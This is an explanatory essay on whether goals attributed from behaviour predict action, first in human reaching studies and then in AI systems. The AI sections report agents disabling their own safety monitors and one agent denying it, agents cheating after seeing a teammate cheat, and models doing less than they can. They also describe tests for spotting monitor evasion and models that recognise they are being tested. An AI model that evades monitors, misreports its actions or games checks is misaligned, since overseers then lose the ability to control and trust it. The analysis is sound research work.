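It isn't obvious why the brain would minimise jerk or torque changes. Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert suggested in 1998 that people only want to be accurate. They assumed that the commands to the muscles are noisy, and that the noise grows with the strength of the command. Suppose the error of a push is typically 10% of its size. One push of size 1 then has a typical error of 0.1. Four pushes of size 1/4 have typical errors of 0.025 each, and because independent errors partly cancel, their sum has a typical error of only 0.05.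 Spreading out the effort therefore makes the end of the movement more accurate. The movement that minimises the variance of the endpoint turns out to be smooth, so on this account smoothness is a by-product of trying to be accurate, which is a goal the person would recognise.

All three models choose a path in advance. The next step, as Todorov (2004) explained, was to define optimality for policies instead of desired paths. In the *optimal feedback control* model that Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan published in 2002, the controller corrects only the deviations that affect the task. If two fingers have to press with a combined force of 10, and one presses too hard by 1 while the other presses too weakly by 1, the total is right and a correction would waste effort. The model therefore predicts that the total will vary much less than the force of either finger. Berret and colleagues' participants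 behaved similarly when they reached with their eyes closed for a vertical bar, which they could touch at any height. Their endpoints varied about three times as much in height as in distance from the bar.

### Fitting costs to movements

Most of these models penalise the square of the error, partly because this makes the mathematics easy. In 2004, Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested whether people do the same. Participants aimed a virtual pea shooter whose peas landed in a lopsided pattern, so the best aim depended on how much worse a large error was than a small one. Suppose 70% of the peas land where one aims and the rest land 10 millimetres to the right. Aiming 3 millimetres to the left of the target minimises the average squared error, while aiming straight at it minimises the average distance from it. If the penalty is the error raised to the power of 1.7, the best aim is 2.3 millimetres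 to the left. Using many such patterns, Körding and Wolpert found a power of about 1.7. The penalty grew roughly with the square of small errors but more slowly for large ones.

In *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (2017), Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues found that people minimised error raised to a power of about 2 in a reaching task. The cursor was shifted from the hand by a hidden amount that varied between reaches and had a lopsided distribution. Participants were told to hit the target, and one group was paid two cents for each hit. Compensating for the most common shift would have earned this group the most, but they compensated for the average shift, as did the unpaid participants. In a second experiment, participants who saw no cursor and learned only whether they had hit the target did compensate for the most common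 shift. Those who also saw their errors minimised roughly the squared error, and repeatedly missed the target as a result.

The penalty for errors therefore depends on the feedback people receive, so a cost function fitted with one kind of feedback would mispredict behaviour with the other. The experiment also makes it harder to say whose cost function it is, because the paid participants presumably wanted the money, yet their arms moved as if squared error mattered more.

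Other studies infer the cost of the movement itself. Berret and colleagues had people touch a bar because most popular costs fit movements between two points but make different predictions when people can choose where to touch the target. Twenty people each made 20 movements from each of five starting postures. A computer searched for the mixture of eight candidate costs that best reproduced each person's average movements. Mechanical energy made up about 40% of the total cost on average, and smoothness at the joints about 35%. The two complement each other, because from some postures energy alone predicts paths that bend too far one way, while smoothness alone predicts paths that bend the other way. But the mixture predicted where people touched the bar less accurately than smoothness alone, with an average error of about 8 centimetres compared with 5.

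Two of the 20 people behaved unusually, and one of them explored the whole bar from trial to trial. The method still fitted costs to both, with no weight on energy. This kind of search always returns the best-fitting mixture of its candidate costs, even for somebody who isn't minimising anything.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, refitted data from 15 people in the same experiment, this time letting the weights change during the movement. The average error in the joint angles fell from 15.4 to 9.6 degrees. Joint acceleration now dominated the cost function instead of energy, with high weights near the start and end of the reach.

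The same movements thus support two different accounts of what people minimise, and weights that change during a movement may even make one cost look like another. Suppose a joint turns with the least possible squared jerk. Its acceleration is then proportional to s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), where s again runs from 0 to 1. The same movement minimises squared acceleration if the weight on acceleration is 1/(s(1 − s)), which is high at the start and end and lowest in the middle. Mehrdad and colleagues found weights of roughly this shape, and jerk wasn't among their seven candidate costs.

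The weights could also change every two time steps. For one person and one posture, this gives 3.5 weights per time step, while the movement has two joint angles per step, so describing the cost takes more numbers than describing the movement. Mehrdad and colleagues' single set of weights for all 15 people and all five postures is a much better summary. It still had a smaller error than the older costs from every posture, although the difference was less than one degree in two of them.

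Oguz, Zhou and Wollherr (2018), in *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions*, studied three-dimensional reaches to nine target areas. They found that the balance between costs on motion and costs on force depended on the arm's position at the start and end of the reach. Predicting a new reach therefore requires a rule for how the balance changes, as well as a list of costs.

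### The same people under new forces

None of these fits shows what people would do if the dynamics changed. Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) tested this directly in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*. They argued that a cost function that explains movement should also predict it in other settings, and that otherwise fitting one is little more than sophisticated curve fitting.

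Eight people steered a virtual mass of 80 kilograms as it crossed a screen in about 1.7 seconds. They controlled its height by pushing or pulling a fixed handle, and earned up to 100 points for ending close to a target halfway up the right-hand edge. In the simplest condition, only their force affected the height. In the second, a mass that dropped below the middle of the screen was pulled down by a force of 65 newtons, as if it had gone over a cliff. Two more conditions added small or large random disturbances, which made a fall more likely. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout, so if people's dislike of effort also stayed the same, one cost function should explain their movements in all four conditions.

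Berniker and colleagues fitted a cost function to each person in the simplest condition only. They based the penalty for missing the target on the points. From the person's movements, they estimated the other weights, on position, speed, force and changes in force, and how noisy the person's actions were. They then computed the best behaviour under this cost function in the other conditions and compared it with the last 200 successful trials in each.

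| | No cliff | Cliff | Cliff, small disturbances | Cliff, large disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between actual and predicted position | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| The same for position and force together | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Highest point above the middle, actual (cm) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Highest point above the middle, predicted (cm) | 2.6 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 11.7 |
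| Strongest downward force, actual (N) | 7 | 12 | 50 | 59 |
| Strongest downward force, predicted (N) | 4 | 8 | 39 | 52 |
| Significant mismatches, out of 32 | 19 | 25 | 29 | 27 |

The costs predicted the general pattern well. With disturbances, people first moved away from the cliff and came down to the target only at the last moment, as the model predicted. The high correlations don't show that the predictions were the right size, because a prediction with the right shape but twice the right size would still have a correlation of 1. When Berniker and colleagues compared the sizes, using four measures for each of the eight people, most of the predictions were significantly wrong, and nobody matched their own model in every condition.

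Berniker and colleagues concluded that they could neither show that people keep a constant sense of effort nor rule it out. They thought the usual quadratic cost was inadequate for the test. This seems fair, since 19 of the 32 comparisons failed even in the condition used to fit the model, so the model can't cleanly test whether the same cost applies in other conditions.

The general pattern isn't strong evidence for the fitted costs either, because almost anyone who dislikes falling off a cliff will keep away from it. A useful comparison would be with people who keep their old policy, because random disturbances would raise their highest point too. Berniker and colleagues ran conditions with disturbances and no cliff, which could have shown how large this effect is, but they used them only for practice.

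Fitted costs can transfer to new conditions when the assumptions behind them are right. In *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) inferred a cost from a simulated controller that balanced a pendulum and did minimise a cost of the form they assumed. Controllers derived from the inferred cost performed better under changed conditions than controllers that copied the behaviour.

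Nobody knows the right form of cost function for human movement. A person who tenses opposing muscles uses energy that a force sensor in the handle can't detect, so a cost function based on handle force may leave out part of the effort. *Dynamical stability and mechanical impedance are optimized when manipulating uncertain dynamically complex objects* (2025) models this tensing as something the person controls, and argues that people also optimise stability.

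### Allowing for noise and false beliefs

Participants in the cliff experiment stayed closer to the edge than the models fitted to them predicted. The predictions assumed that everyone knew the size of the disturbances, but participants may have underestimated them, or they may have minded the effort of climbing back less than the fitted costs implied. As in other behaviour, different combinations of beliefs and costs can explain the same movement.

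Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, try to separate the possible causes of a person's movements. They reanalysed data from three people who used a mouse to follow a blurred blob that wandered at random across a screen. A cursor may lag behind the blob because the person can't see the blob well, doesn't want to make large movements, or expects it to turn back. These causes affect the timing and size of corrections differently. For instance, a person who believes the blob has momentum will tend to overshoot it. Straub and Rothkopf's fullest model infers how uncertain the person's vision is, how variable their actions are, how costly they find movement, and how they believe the blob moves.

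According to this model, two of the three people wrongly believed that the blob had a velocity that carried over from one moment to the next. Tracking simulated with the full model reproduced the time pattern of people's responses with a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.61 for a model that explained them by vision alone.

The same three people had also taken a conventional eye test with the same blobs, so Straub and Rothkopf could check their estimates of visual uncertainty against a separate measurement. For all but the faintest blobs, the model that included only vision overestimated visual uncertainty by a factor of 3.5 on average, and the full model by a factor of 2.4. Part of the full model's estimate must therefore reflect something other than eyesight, perhaps inattention or a limit on how fast people can plan. Nobody has an equivalent test for the cost of moving, so errors in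 that estimate are harder to notice.

Straub and Rothkopf also tested how well the models predict new conditions, using another dataset in which three people followed a target with a finger. The target wandered by a different amount in each of five conditions. Straub and Rothkopf fitted the models to four conditions and used them to predict the fifth, and the full model predicted it best. This is good evidence that something about each person stays the same when the target moves differently, but the forces on the hand didn't change.

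Similar methods now exist for more realistic cases. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) allows for noise that grows with effort, as Harris and Wolpert assumed. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty and behavioral costs* (2023) extends the approach to nonlinear dynamics, which the cliff experiment would need.

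### A cost of time

The clearest success so far concerns how fast people choose to move. Effort alone can't explain this, because the least tiring movement is usually a very slow one, so researchers add a cost for the time that passes. Suppose that a hand moves a distance A through a thick liquid at constant speed, against a resistance of b times the speed. The total squared force is b²A²/T, so if each second costs c, the best duration minimises

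b²A²/T + cT

which gives T = bA/√c. A researcher who times one movement can work out c, and then predict that a liquid with twice the resistance will double the duration.

In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026) made a prediction of this kind with a more realistic model. Twenty people turned the wrist through angles from 18 to 90 degrees at whatever speed they liked, while wearing a motorised device that could resist the movement. Verdel and colleagues fitted costs of effort and time to the average movements without resistance. These costs predicted how long the average person would take, and how much work they would do, at two levels of resistance. People who were fast without resistance also tended to be fast with it.

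Verdel and colleagues then connected the participants in pairs by a virtual elastic band. Without resistance, both partners moved faster than they had alone. Verdel and colleagues suppose this happens because partners are unsure of each other's timing and try to avoid sudden changes in the force between them. Their model kept the effort cost of the average person and the time cost of the faster partners, and added one weight for those changes in force. Over 30 conditions, its typical error in duration was 29 milliseconds with a loose band and 51 milliseconds with a stiff one.

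A much simpler rule, that pairs move at the faster partner's usual speed, was about as accurate, with errors of 35 and 38 milliseconds. But it couldn't explain why pairs moved faster than either partner alone.

This experiment avoids two weaknesses of the cliff experiment, because the cost function fitted the original condition well and the new forces produced large, simple changes in duration. But it is an easier test, since the cost function only had to predict an average person's speed and work, while Berniker and colleagues tried to predict the details of each individual's movements.

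### Habits and movements that are good enough

Gerald Loeb argued in 2012 that people settle for movements that are good enough. That year, Aymar de Rugy and colleagues argued that people coordinate their muscles by habit. Either view could explain why so many cost functions fit ordinary movements. Years of practice remove most of the waste from a habit, so a habitual movement will be close to optimal under many sensible cost functions, even if the brain never computes or compares those functions.

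Berret and colleagues found stretches of the bar where the cost of touching it was within 10% of the minimum, and suggested that people may only try to keep the cost below a threshold. If so, the cost function is much harder to infer. In the earlier system that drifts away from its target, a gain of 3 was optimal when squared error had three times the weight of squared effort, but any gain between about 2.2 and 4.4 keeps the total cost within 10% of the minimum. An observer who assumed perfect optimality would infer an error-to-effort weight ratio of 0.36 from the lowest of these gains and 10.8 from the highest.

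Defenders of optimal control can reply that a threshold still has to apply to some cost, and that a habit may be the stored result of earlier optimisation. The participants in the cliff experiment didn't just repeat an old movement, but they had enough time to form a new habit during the 150 trials in each condition that came before the ones Berniker and colleagues analysed. Those discarded trials would provide the best evidence, because a person who works out movements from a cost should adjust as soon as they understand the new forces, while a person who relies on habit should adjust gradually, through success and failure. The difference may be hard to see, though, because understanding new forces also takes practice.

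After Verdel and colleagues disconnected their pairs of participants, the slower partners still moved faster than they had at the start. With a fixed cost and the original forces, they should have returned to their original speed. Either practice had given them a new habit, or their cost of time had risen. Asking them to make a quite different movement, such as walking across the room, could distinguish the two explanations, because a higher cost of time should speed up walking as well, but a habit of turning the wrist faster shouldn't.

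### Transfer and the three views of goals

Some people hold that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour. On that view, the natural test of a proposed goal is whether it predicts new movements, and the answer can be a matter of degree. Verdel and colleagues' cost of time predicts movements under forces not used to fit it, so it is a good candidate for something people are pursuing. The cliff experiment supports a rough goal, reaching the target without wasting effort, much better than it supports the precise weights. Where a habit predicts behaviour better than any cost function, people who hold this view should attribute the habit.

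A realist wants to know whether an internal goal causes the behaviour, and transfer to new movements doesn't settle that. Transfer may fail because the researcher chose the wrong form of cost or misjudged the person's beliefs. It could also succeed in someone with no stored cost function, because practice under each set of forces could produce near-optimal movements. A realist who attributes goals based on a behaviour's history may still see a goal in that case, if learning kept these movements because they saved time and effort.

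Sceptics expected failures like those in the cliff experiment. Verdel and colleagues' success counts against them, because a mere restatement of people's old movements would have predicted no change under resistance. But sceptics also have an argument from physics. Light passing from air into water bends so that it takes the quickest route. The same principle correctly predicts its path through glass or any other arrangement of materials, yet nobody concludes that light has the goal of arriving quickly.

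Transfer therefore shows that a cost is more than a fit to the original movements, but not that it is a goal. A follower of Dennett can treat light like the falling stone, because the ordinary law of refraction predicts its path just as easily, whereas no equally simple law is known for the arm. A realist can instead distinguish the arm from light by pointing to the brain. Verdel and colleagues cite evidence that dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, influences how vigorously people move. If changing a person's dopamine level altered the speed of all their movements by the amounts that a different cost of time predicts, the cost would correspond to something inside the person, which could not be true of light.

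## Whether attributed goals predict what AI systems do

Attributed goals are in some ways easier to test in AI systems than in people. Researchers can run the same system thousands of times, change its surroundings and look up how its developers trained it. Developers also need to know whether attributed goals predict behaviour, because they want to anticipate what a system will do in situations they haven't tried.

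### A known goal with unknown beliefs

Predicting a system can be difficult even for an observer who knows its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about a system once its environment changes. They assume that the observer knows what the system maximises, that the system always takes the action it expects to be best, and that its world model correctly predicts the results of each action in its training environment.

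In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to make as many patients as possible recover. There are five equally common kinds of patient, which neither the system nor the observer can tell apart:

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Yes | No |
| 2 | Poor | Yes | No |
| 3 | Poor | No | Yes |
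| 4 | Good | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Poor | No | No |

Treatment A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so the system learns to choose A. Suppose it must then treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The training data show how A and B work in patients whose blood pressure is good without the second drug, but not how they work in the other three kinds of patient once that drug has changed their blood pressure. One world model that fits all the training data implies that A would now work for 80% of patients and B for 20%. Another that fits equally well implies 40% for A and 80% for B. Systems with these two models would behave identically in training, but the first would now choose A and the second B.

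Bellot and colleagues calculate how much such models can differ. The 40% of patients who had good blood pressure anyway add 0.4 to the recovery rate with A and 0.2 to the rate with B, whatever the system's model predicts for the rest. In the worst case for A, the other 60% all recover with B and none recover with A, so the advantage of A is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for B, the reverse happens, and its advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. The system would have to prefer a treatment whose worst-case advantage was positive. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

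Prediction would have been easier if patients with good blood pressure had been more common in training. If their recovery rates had stayed the same, the worst case for A would have become positive once they made up more than two thirds of the total, and the observer could then have ruled out B.

Training in several environments also narrows the range, since each one eliminates some world models. Data from the new environment can help too. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, they can't rule out any choice, whatever the system did in training. If they also know that 90% of the new patients have good blood pressure, the two worst cases for those patients are about −0.55 and −1, which is slightly more informative but still not enough to rule out a choice.

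Knowledge of causes can help even more. Suppose the system has learned that patients with good blood pressure don't differ from the others in any other way that affects recovery. It should then expect the drug to make everyone respond as those patients did. A would then work for everybody and B for half, so the system will choose A. Bellot and colleagues show that even a weaker assumption, that the patients are comparable only after allowing for some measured factor, narrows the range.

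Nobody knows exactly what real systems maximise. If the medical system uses its own definition of recovery, which agrees with the official one in at least 90% of official recoveries, the worst cases fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the two definitions are unrelated, the worst cases fall to −1 and past behaviour gives no information about future choices.

Behaviour also does not determine what the system believes about its own decisions. A system that gives everybody treatment A might believe that none of its patients would have done better with B, or that 20% of them would have. It could therefore make the same choices whether it believes that it harms nobody or that it harms many people.

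### The coin and the end of the level

The agent mentioned earlier that kept running to the right had a different problem, which was that its training environment gave no way to tell whether it wanted the coin or wanted to go right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained it on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

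When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent's skills carry over to a new environment but the intended goal doesn't. To distinguish this from incompetence, they used Orseau and colleagues' calculation on a small grid. For a system that went to where its goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was an agent. For one that had memorised a route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 7%.

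The share of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because coins often lie on the way to the end of the level and an agent can collect many without aiming for them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the relocated coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The difference may be due only to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent could have been going right or heading for the wall beside which the coin had always stood. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, so "going right" was the better description.

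Looking inside the agent would have suggested the other answer. During training, a second part of the network, called the critic, estimates how many points the agent can still expect from each situation. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible. Someone searching for a stored goal might have taken these estimates for one and predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. But the critic only helps to train the part that chooses the moves, so a realist can reply that it was the wrong place to look.

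When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ignored it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere in the level. A few exceptions can therefore be enough to make the intended goal more likely, provided somebody thinks of the right ones. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

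### Ability and willingness

A language model receives its goal in words, so the question is often whether it pursues the goal it was given. Poor results can mean that it isn't trying or that it isn't able. MacDermott and colleagues' measure doesn't separate the two, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed one that does. It compares a model's results with what the model could have achieved by making full use of its own abilities:

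goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues first had each model estimate the height of a single block, as a separate task, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made errors of the same size while building. Suppose random choices give towers averaging 15 centimetres, the simulated towers average 18, and the model's actual towers average 17. Its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it measures as well as it can while building.

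None of the eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly reached 1 on this task. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, and one reading was 11.3 centimetres although no block was taller than 10. Its output included a note that it should probably measure again, but it built the wrong towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it.

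The models ranked in roughly the same order on four tasks. Most of those with high scores were also more likely to rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score measures a property of the model that is consistent across tasks, although all the tasks involved blocks.

A low score is harder to interpret as evidence about a model's goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how fully the models pursued the goal in the instructions. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, and a goal of brevity would favour measuring each block only once. A model could also score low because it failed to see how measuring fits into the larger task, though Everitt and colleagues found little sign of this in the models' reasoning.

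The eight models are several generations old, but newer ones also seem to do less than they can. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. When the prompt included an appeal to perform well, a panel of other language models preferred the result to text written without the appeal 76.8% of the time, not counting ties. These texts were longer and used rarer words, which may have impressed the judges more than they would impress a person. But a separate model, which didn't know the panel's verdicts, rated the essays as arguing in more depth and the translations as more fluent.

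### Utilities fitted to choices

Other researchers ask what models prefer when nobody gives them a goal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They then fitted a utility to every outcome. The probability of choosing x over y in their model is

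P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. As with noisy rationality, a bigger difference in utility makes the choice more predictable.

A model with no real preferences would fit such a formula badly. If it chose at random in every pair, a quarter of all triples of outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle in the largest models. Larger models also rated a gamble closer to the average rating of its possible results, and they valued situations by their probable results. The link between situations and results disappeared from the ratings when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the probabilities connecting them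 with unrealistic ones, which suggests that the models' ratings took cause and effect into account.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves to choices about different numbers of lives and calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

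They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore predicted what these models said, but the choices were hypothetical and the answers had no consequences.

Critics doubt that the preferences are stable enough to belong to the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' measured cultural preferences changed considerably with the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection by rewording their questions and translating them into seven languages, and the fitted utilities remained stable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead, asking five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a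 Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and collected more than 1.2 million decisions.

The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another changed by a factor of 2.47 in the median case. A model that treats ten lives in one country as equal to one in another when asked directly might treat four, or 25, as equal to one when writing a news article. Changing the task had much larger effects than rewording. In a part of the study about countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the task, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least.

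These results can both be right, because a capable model may rank outcomes with hardly any cycles in one task and produce an equally consistent but different ranking in another. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) goes further and looks for several rankings behind the repeated choices of a single model. If a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour, it is reasonable to attribute different preferences to a model in different tasks, but a developer who has measured its preferences in one task then knows much less about its preferences in other tasks.

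In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. In one experiment, each model chose between doing a number of items and doing twice as many of the same kind. Most models chose the shorter version more often for dull work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of work took about the same amount of text. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, preference cycles were rarer in more capable models.

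Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then worked out questions to which those texts would be good answers. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all the ordinary ones. A sceptic could say that this only restates what was already known, since a model that tends to write a certain kind of text also tends to choose questions that call for it. The aversion to dull work is harder to dismiss this way, because developers often reward models for such work in training.

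Preferences of this kind may still not be goals that a model works towards. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities much as Mazeika and colleagues did, and could then predict 94.4% of the choices they hadn't used for the fit. They next told the models that the texts they wrote would be entered in a competition, and that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Over 8,400 pairs of texts, judges preferred the one written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

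Somebody who would rather save dogs than cats might write an equally good essay for either, but the models did no better for their favourite outcomes than when no outcome was on offer, even though they had improved when urged to perform well. They may not have believed the sponsor was real. Yet their work got worse when the supposed sponsor was going to fund something harmful, and the judges preferred these texts to ones written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. That could be a habit from training against harmful requests, since Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

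So the same fitted utilities predicted one kind of behaviour very well and another not at all. These models seem to have preferences between outcomes described to them. Calling the outcomes they prefer their goals would suggest that they put effort into bringing them about, and the evidence so far is against that.

### Incidents with more than one explanation

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent, which had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project. It then denied doing so, as ABC News also reported in *OpenAI says its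 AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and could not say whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

Either explanation fits the first incident, since an agent would have switched off the alerts whether it took them for forbidden messages or wanted to avoid attention. The denial looks worse, but it could be a lie or an inaccurate report by an agent that had kept poor track of what it copied.

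An incident is evidence of evasion only to the extent that evasion makes it more likely. Suppose an evasive agent would disable a monitor in one job out of ten, and an overzealous agent in one out of twenty. A single incident then doubles the odds of evasion. If the odds were 1 to 50 beforehand, they are now 1 to 25, which is worth investigating but far from proof.

Goals attributed to an agent working alone may also fail to predict what it does in a team. Suppose an agent almost never cheats when it works alone, but usually cheats once it has seen a teammate get away with it. An observer who had only watched it work alone would have called it honest.

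A policy covers every situation, so asking whether the cheating comes from the agent or from its situation doesn't help. An agent that works honestly alone but cheats alongside a teammate that cheats has one policy, and the experimenter has seen more of it by adding the teammate. Predicting what the agent will do depends on which goal, if any, explains both the honesty and the cheating. The agent may have wanted all along to have its work accepted and learned from the teammate how to achieve that by cheating. It may have concluded that the rules were looser than it had thought, or it may just have copied what it saw.

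Further experiments could help separate these explanations. If the experimenter visibly rejects the teammate's cheat, an agent whose only goal is acceptance should learn that cheating doesn't work, though it might still cheat if it expects to go undetected. An agent that merely copies a particular trick should stay honest on new tasks where the trick is useless. The experimenter could also tell some agents about a shortcut that no teammate has used, and remind others, after the teammate cheats, that the rules still apply.

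In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring from anecdotes that AI systems are scheming. They compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers were fond of their animals and impressed by striking anecdotes, and they often lacked the controls that would have exposed simpler explanations. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could form sentences, but when he studied video recordings, he found that many of Nim's signs imitated what the teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of AI, where a few dramatic transcripts can attract more attention than how often a model does the same thing when no hostile motive could explain it.

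The usual reply is that waiting for certainty is risky because AI agents, unlike the chimpanzee Nim, operate people's computers. Mazeika and colleagues point out that models will keep acquiring whatever values their training produces while people debate whether those values are real. If there is a 4% chance that an agent tends to evade monitoring, and the damage could cost a thousand times as much as a precaution, the precaution is well worth taking.

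Both sides can be right about different decisions. A company can stop agents from altering their own monitors without knowing why one of them did so, because the restriction protects against both overzealous agents and those trying to evade monitoring. Choosing a lasting remedy requires knowing the reason. Clearer instructions might correct an agent that misunderstood its job, but they would do little about one that evades monitoring, and they might even make people wrongly think the problem had gone away.

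### Controls that separate rival goals

The monitors in OpenAI's incidents have something in common with the coin at the end of the level. If a monitor is also an obstacle to the job, removing it serves two possible goals at once. An experimenter can separate them by giving the agent matched tasks that differ only in what stands in its way:

| Task | Agent that wants to finish the job | Agent that wants to avoid monitoring |
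|---|---|---|
| The monitor blocks the job | Disables the monitor | Disables the monitor |
| A harmless component blocks the job | Disables the component | Has no special reason to disable it |
| The monitor doesn't block the job | Leaves the monitor alone | Disables the monitor |

An agent can have both goals, so an experimenter has to compare how often the behaviour occurs in each version. This takes many runs if the behaviour is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate of 5% and one of 10%, the experimenter needs about 435 runs of each version. A company that sees two incidents among an unknown number of similar jobs can't make this comparison.

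To test for misunderstanding, the experimenter repeats the task with a clarified instruction that the monitor must stay on even if the job then fails. If the agent complies, it had probably misjudged what the user wanted. If it still disables the monitor, misunderstanding becomes much less likely, but the agent may be trying to finish the job rather than to avoid being watched. This test therefore works best together with the matched tasks.

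Experimenters can isolate a single motive by changing the incentives. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which models give up some of their own fictional credits so that other models get more. They may care about the others, but they may also expect something in return. Helping another model get a task it prefers, in a single encounter, is stronger evidence of concern because the helper has less to gain. The experimenter can then change only the other model's preferences. If the helper's choices change to match, and every other reason for them has been removed, the remaining explanation is concern for those preferences. The same reasoning applies to monitoring. If an agent disables a monitor more often when the monitor's records could have consequences for it, the agent is not responding to the monitor only as an obstacle.

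All of these controls become less reliable if a model recognises that it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals could behave well under evaluation because that serves its purposes. In tests it recognises, a model that wants to follow instructions behaves the same as one that wants to appear to follow them, so running more of these tests does not distinguish the two. The experimenter needs some tasks that the model takes for ordinary work. One approach is to build tests from records of real jobs, vary how artificial they look, and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it shows more signs of suspicion.

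Recognising that a scenario is artificial can also lead a model to behave worse than it would in real use. A model that takes an elaborate scenario for fiction may play the villain because the story seems to call for one, while the same model might not tamper with the monitor when repairing a company's software.

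## What learning human values from behaviour requires

Ruth drives home along a motorway every evening. On nine evenings out of ten she leaves at exit 12, and on the tenth she carries on to exit 13 and gets home ten minutes later. A traffic planner wants to know how many cars to expect at each exit. A company wants to build a self-driving car that can take her home even when the motorway is closed. The maker of a navigation app wants to warn her when she is about to make a mistake. All three have the same records of her trips, but they need to learn different things from them.

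### Copying, transferring and correcting

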